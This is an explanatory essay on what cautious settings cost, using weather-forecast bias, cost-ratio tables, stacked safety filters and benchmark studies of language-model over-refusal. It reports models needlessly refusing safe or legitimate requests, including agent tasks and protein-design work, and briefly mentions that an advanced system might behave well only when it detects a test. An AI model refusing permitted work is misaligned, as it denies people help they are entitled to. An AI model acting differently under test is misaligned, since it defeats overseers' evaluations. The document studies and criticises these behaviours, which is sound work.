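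The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that searching for bad inputs can't provide enough assurance, because users may search harder than the testers did, and an advanced system might behave well whenever it detects a test. It proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure instead. If a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, each with probability 1 in 100, the estimate would be 10^−40, and no one would need to find an example to calculate it.

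Such estimates can be badly wrong if the features aren't independent. Suppose a network calculates the same complicated yes-or-no answer twice and checks whether the two results match. They always do, but a method that treats them as unrelated coin flips would put the probability of a match at 50%. Even an accurate estimate applies only to the assumed inputs, which may differ from those in real use.

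The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a later success with simple networks with random parameters. Using about as much computation as running N samples, its method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. The researchers also trained a student network on an estimate of its distillation loss calculated without samples, but this did not outperform ordinary training.

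If a dangerous event never occurs in the training data, it adds nothing to a weighted loss, however large its weight. Training on estimates based on the network's structure could eventually fix this, because such estimates could include the event anyway, but the method doesn't yet work on trained networks. For now, a developer has to add examples of the event to the training data before weighting it can have any effect.

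## Measuring what the caution costs

A more cautious model makes more of the less serious errors, and these still harm someone. Rain forecasts are a good place to measure this, because anyone with a rain gauge can compare the stated chance of rain with how often it rained.

For years, when The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) reproduces parts of an article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who describes this "wet bias" as intentional. Viewers blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but don't mind an unexpectedly dry day. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, said that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble".

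### Who gained and who lost from the wet bias

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared about 169,000 of the company's forecasts from 2004 to 2006 with rainfall records at 42 US locations. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so the bias mainly affected forecasts of a low chance of rain.

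Bickel and Kim suggest a less deliberate cause. The company's forecasters edited descriptions rather than probabilities. When they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, software made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. A chance of precipitation of up to 29% counted as dry, and the software seems to have treated all such chances as nearly equivalent. Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to fix a tool whose errors please its viewers.

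The cost to a viewer depends on how much worse getting wet is for them than carrying an umbrella needlessly. Suppose carrying it needlessly costs 1 and getting wet costs r, so that taking the umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 1/(1 + r). If r is below 4, the viewer leaves the umbrella at home whether the chance is 20% or 5.5%. If r is above about 17, the viewer takes it either way. In between, the inflated 20% figure leads the viewer to take an umbrella when leaving it at home would cost less on average. With r = 9, carrying an umbrella on 100 such days costs 94.5, and leaving it at home costs 49.5.

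So nobody who acts sensibly on the stated chance gains from the bias. It helps the broadcaster, which gets fewer complaints, and some careless viewers, such as a person who ought to carry an umbrella at a 3% chance of rain but never bothers below 15%. It can hurt outdoor businesses. Rhodes reports in *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* that Chester Zoo and other British attractions complained that a single rain-cloud icon for a mostly dry day could put visitors off.

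Rhodes also concludes that two UK apps overestimated the chance of rain, because they rated rain more likely than not 17% of the time and it rained only 12% of the time. But calibrated forecasts could produce the same figures. If a calibrated app gives a 60% chance of rain 17% of the time and a 2% chance otherwise, it should rain about 12% of the time. Finding a bias requires comparing each stated chance with how often it rained when the app gave that chance.

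In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) did this with almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The table gives The Weather Channel's results for three US regions, from *TWC Central*, *TWC South* and *TWC East North Central*. These forecasts were for one to nine days ahead, so their results aren't directly comparable with the same-day figure of 5.5%.

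| Stated chance of rain | Rain observed, Central | Rain observed, South | Rain observed, East North Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| 40% | 48% | 48% | 44% |
| 60% | 44% | 40% | 39% |
| 80% | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| 100% | 93% | 90% | 77% |

Rain was less common after a 60% forecast than after a 40% one. In the earlier data, more than half of the 60% forecasts were made eight or nine days ahead, and human forecasters rarely edited those. Nationwide, the average forecast was only about 1 percentage point too low, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

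The National Weather Service, the US government forecaster, understated the chance of rain by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Part of that gap may exist because the service usually didn't display 10% chances, and Bickel and colleagues counted missing figures as zero. The service's forecasts were still more informative than The Weather Channel's. In the cooler months, its next-day forecasts had 47% less squared error than always stating the average frequency of rain, compared with 42% for The Weather Channel. A small average bias is therefore poor evidence that a forecast is useful.

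### Reporting a cautious model

A developer should report enough for users to repeat the umbrella calculation with their own costs, starting with both error rates at the chosen setting. Suppose a developer compares three systems on 10,000 cases, of which 100 are hazardous. A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs r.

| System | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost, r = 5 | Cost, r = 10 | Cost, r = 30 | Cost, r = 100 |
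|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Moderate | 40 | 50 | 99.1% | 250 | 450 | 1,250 | 4,050 |
| Cautious | 10 | 400 | 95.9% | 450 | 500 | 700 | 1,400 |

The cautious system ranks last on accuracy, behind one that never raises an alarm, but it has the lowest total cost whenever r is above about 11.7. If the plausible values of r run from 20 to 100, the cautious system is the best choice, and nobody needs to agree on an exact figure.

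If the plausible range is 3 to 25, it includes the ratio at which the best system changes. Averaging the cost over the range doesn't settle which system to choose, because the result depends on how the ratios are weighted. With equal weight on every ratio, the mean ratio is 14 and the cautious system has the lower average cost, at 540 against 610. With equal weight on each doubling of the ratio, the mean is about 10.4 and the moderate system has the lower average cost, at 465 against 504. In that case, the developer should publish the costs across the range and try to find out more about the harms.

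Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, make a similar case against judging medical models by accuracy or by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so dividing every probability by ten leaves it unchanged, even though a patient with a 5% risk then appears to have a 0.5% risk. With r = 99, the alarm threshold is 1%, so the alarm doesn't sound and the expected cost for that patient rises from 0.95 to 4.95. A hospital that chose between models by AUC could easily pick one with unusable probabilities.

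Flores and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard risk score for deaths in intensive care. The score separated high and low risks more sharply for African American patients than for white patients, so its AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients. But its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for them and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The public data contain too few African American patients to generalize from, so the example shows a weakness of AUC more than it shows how the score performs in general.

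The base rate, or share of patients who have the condition, can differ tenfold between a clinic and a specialist ward, so a model that is best in one may not be best in the other. One remedy is to fix the cost ratio and average the cost of decisions over a plausible range of base rates.

The report should also give calibration before and after the developer adds the caution. For each stated probability, it should list the number of cases and how often harm followed. Bickel and Kim's check of weather forecasts shows how to allow for chance. If 4,930 forecasts of 20% were accurate and the cases were independent, the observed frequency would be between about 18.5% and 21.5% in 99% of such samples. The observed frequency was 5.5%, far outside that range. Weather on neighbouring days and in neighbouring cities is related, which widens the range, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

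### Margins added at several stages

In a large organisation, several teams may each add a safety margin without knowing that the others have done the same. Suppose a delivery has three independent stages, each planned by a different team. The time each stage takes follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and each team plans for its 90th percentile because it considers lateness nine times as bad as earliness. Each team adds 12.8 minutes to its average, so the three margins total 38.4 minutes.

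Independent delays partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √3, or 17.3 minutes, instead of 30. The combined margin is 2.22 standard deviations, which reaches the 98.7th percentile. Planning for that percentile makes sense only if lateness is 75 times as bad as earliness, which nobody in the organisation believes.

The next table extends the calculation. Costs are in minutes of earliness, and each minute late counts as nine.

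| Stages | Percentile reached | Implied cost ratio | Cost with one correct margin | Cost with a margin at every stage | Cost with no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 28 | 24.8 | 27.6 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 98.7% | 75 | 30.4 | 39.2 | 69.1 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 480 | 39.2 | 64.2 | 89.2 |
| 10 | 99.997% | 39,000 | 55.5 | 128.2 | 126.2 |

With three stages, the repeated margins add about 9 minutes' worth of unnecessary cost but are still far better than no margin. With ten stages, they are slightly worse than no margin, as a fixed margin can also be when conditions are calm.

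To fix this, each team can pass on its full distribution, or at least its mean and standard deviation, so that one person can add a single margin of 22.2 minutes at the end. If the three teams have to plan separately, each should aim for its 77th percentile. Both figures assume that the delays are independent. If one snowstorm slows all three stages equally, the delays don't cancel, and the three 90th percentiles add up to the 90th percentile of the total.

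Safety filters can accumulate in the same way. Suppose each filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, their errors are independent, and the system refuses any request that at least one filter flags. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, two filters miss an average of 1 harmful request and block about 965 harmless ones. A third filter reduces the average number of misses to 0.1 and blocks about 447 more harmless requests. The third filter is worth adding only if a miss is at least about 500 times as bad as a needless refusal.

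### When users discount the warnings

These totals assume that users heed every alarm. In the earlier example, the moderate system raises 110 alarms, of which 60 are real, and the cautious one raises 490, of which 90 are real. If users heed 95% of the moderate system's alarms, they avoid 57 hazards. They avoid more with the cautious system only if they heed more than 63% of its alarms, even though four out of five are false.

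People can also come to discount accurate warnings. A viewer who noticed that The Weather Channel's 20% meant about 5% might start dividing every forecast by four. That viewer would then read a 60% same-day chance, which was accurate, as 15%.

Surveys give some idea of how much inaccuracy people tolerate. In *That's not what my app says*, people who considered their weather app accurate also trusted it more. Most didn't count a rain forecast as wrong if they stayed dry but it rained nearby, so not every false alarm reduces trust. Trust could also affect how accurate an app seems, because people may judge an app more kindly if they already trust it.

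Fear of losing trust can cause harm. In 1997, as Curry's excerpts recount, the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would reach 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold 52. The service's past errors implied a 35% chance that the water would go over the top. It published only the 49-foot prediction because its forecasters worried that admitting uncertainty would weaken public confidence. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes. At a 35% chance of flooding, extra protection would have been worthwhile if the losses it prevented in a flood were more than about three times its cost.

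Stating the 35% chance, instead of biasing the forecast to warn the city, would have let residents and officials each weigh the consequences they faced. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* cites research suggesting that people can understand probabilities and may find them more useful for decisions.

### Needless refusals by language models

Measured over-refusal rates depend heavily on the test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on several public test sets in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, an older set, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject. The safe prompts in both sets look dangerous, so neither range estimates how often the models refuse ordinary requests.

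In specialist fields, refusal rates can differ widely between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. Each set used the same task with a harmless, a borderline and a potentially dangerous target protein. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

A high refusal rate could mean that a model detects danger well or that it refuses biology in general. Weidener and colleagues therefore also subtracted the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 out of 1, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and did no better on dangerous prompts, so its extra refusals brought no measured safety benefit. But this score gives the two refusal rates equal weight, and a researcher with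 a legitimate reason to study a dangerous protein would count some of the "correct" refusals as errors.

When a model runs a chain of tasks, a single refusal can lose more than one answer. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design process stops the whole process. If each of ten steps has an independent 2% chance of a needless refusal, about 18% of runs will fail.

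Recent releases differ in what they give up for safety:

- Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on a test of long agent projects, and nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in another evaluation, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026). For its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but still chose a "wider safety margin" that blocks some harmless uses.
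- Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones, Anthropic reports.
- GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

The last result shows that a better model can reduce both errors at once. Any given model still has a trade-off between them. For example, OPSA's safety training increased needless refusals in all five models tested.

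### Harm from saying nothing

The earlier scoring rule gave a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −k and a refusal zero, as if silence were harmless. If declining instead costs d, answering is better when

p − k(1 − p) > −d, which means p > (k − d)/(1 + k),

where p is the probability that the answer is right. With k = 9, the confidence needed falls from 90% to 80% if d is 1, and to 50% if d is 4. For someone asking whether chest pain needs an ambulance, silence could be almost as harmful as a wrong answer, and the threshold would then be close to zero. A cost statement that lists only the harm from wrong answers makes the model refuse too often.

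Models rarely refused medical questions outright in at least one recent test. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44%, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. But about 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, so its overall rate understates how often it refused questions in those languages. The test counted explicit refusals that gave no useful information, but not evasive answers. Measuring the harm would also require finding out what people did after a refusal, since some would find a doctor and others would wait.

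### Whether the costs are recoverable

Defenders of cautious settings reply that a person can recover from a needless refusal, while some errors are permanent. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) makes a practical version of this argument. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus, answers instead. Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without these safeguards, so for a user who triggers them on 5% of requests, the realistic alternative was to use Opus for everything.

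This is a good argument where a fallback exists, because the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models. That loss still has to be counted. Suppose a service handles a million harmless requests a day and sends 5% of them to the weaker model, and this caution prevents 10 harmful answers. That is 5,000 downgrades for each harmful answer prevented, which is well worth it if the answers would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but not if they would have helped someone write spam.

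The argument is weaker where no fallback exists or where delay can cause irreversible harm. The homeowners of Grand Forks could not undo the flood, and a patient who waits too long for treatment may not recover. The earlier strict limits for catastrophes should therefore cover permanent harm from staying silent as well as from acting. Among the settings that meet those limits, the developer should choose the one whose remaining errors do the least total harm.
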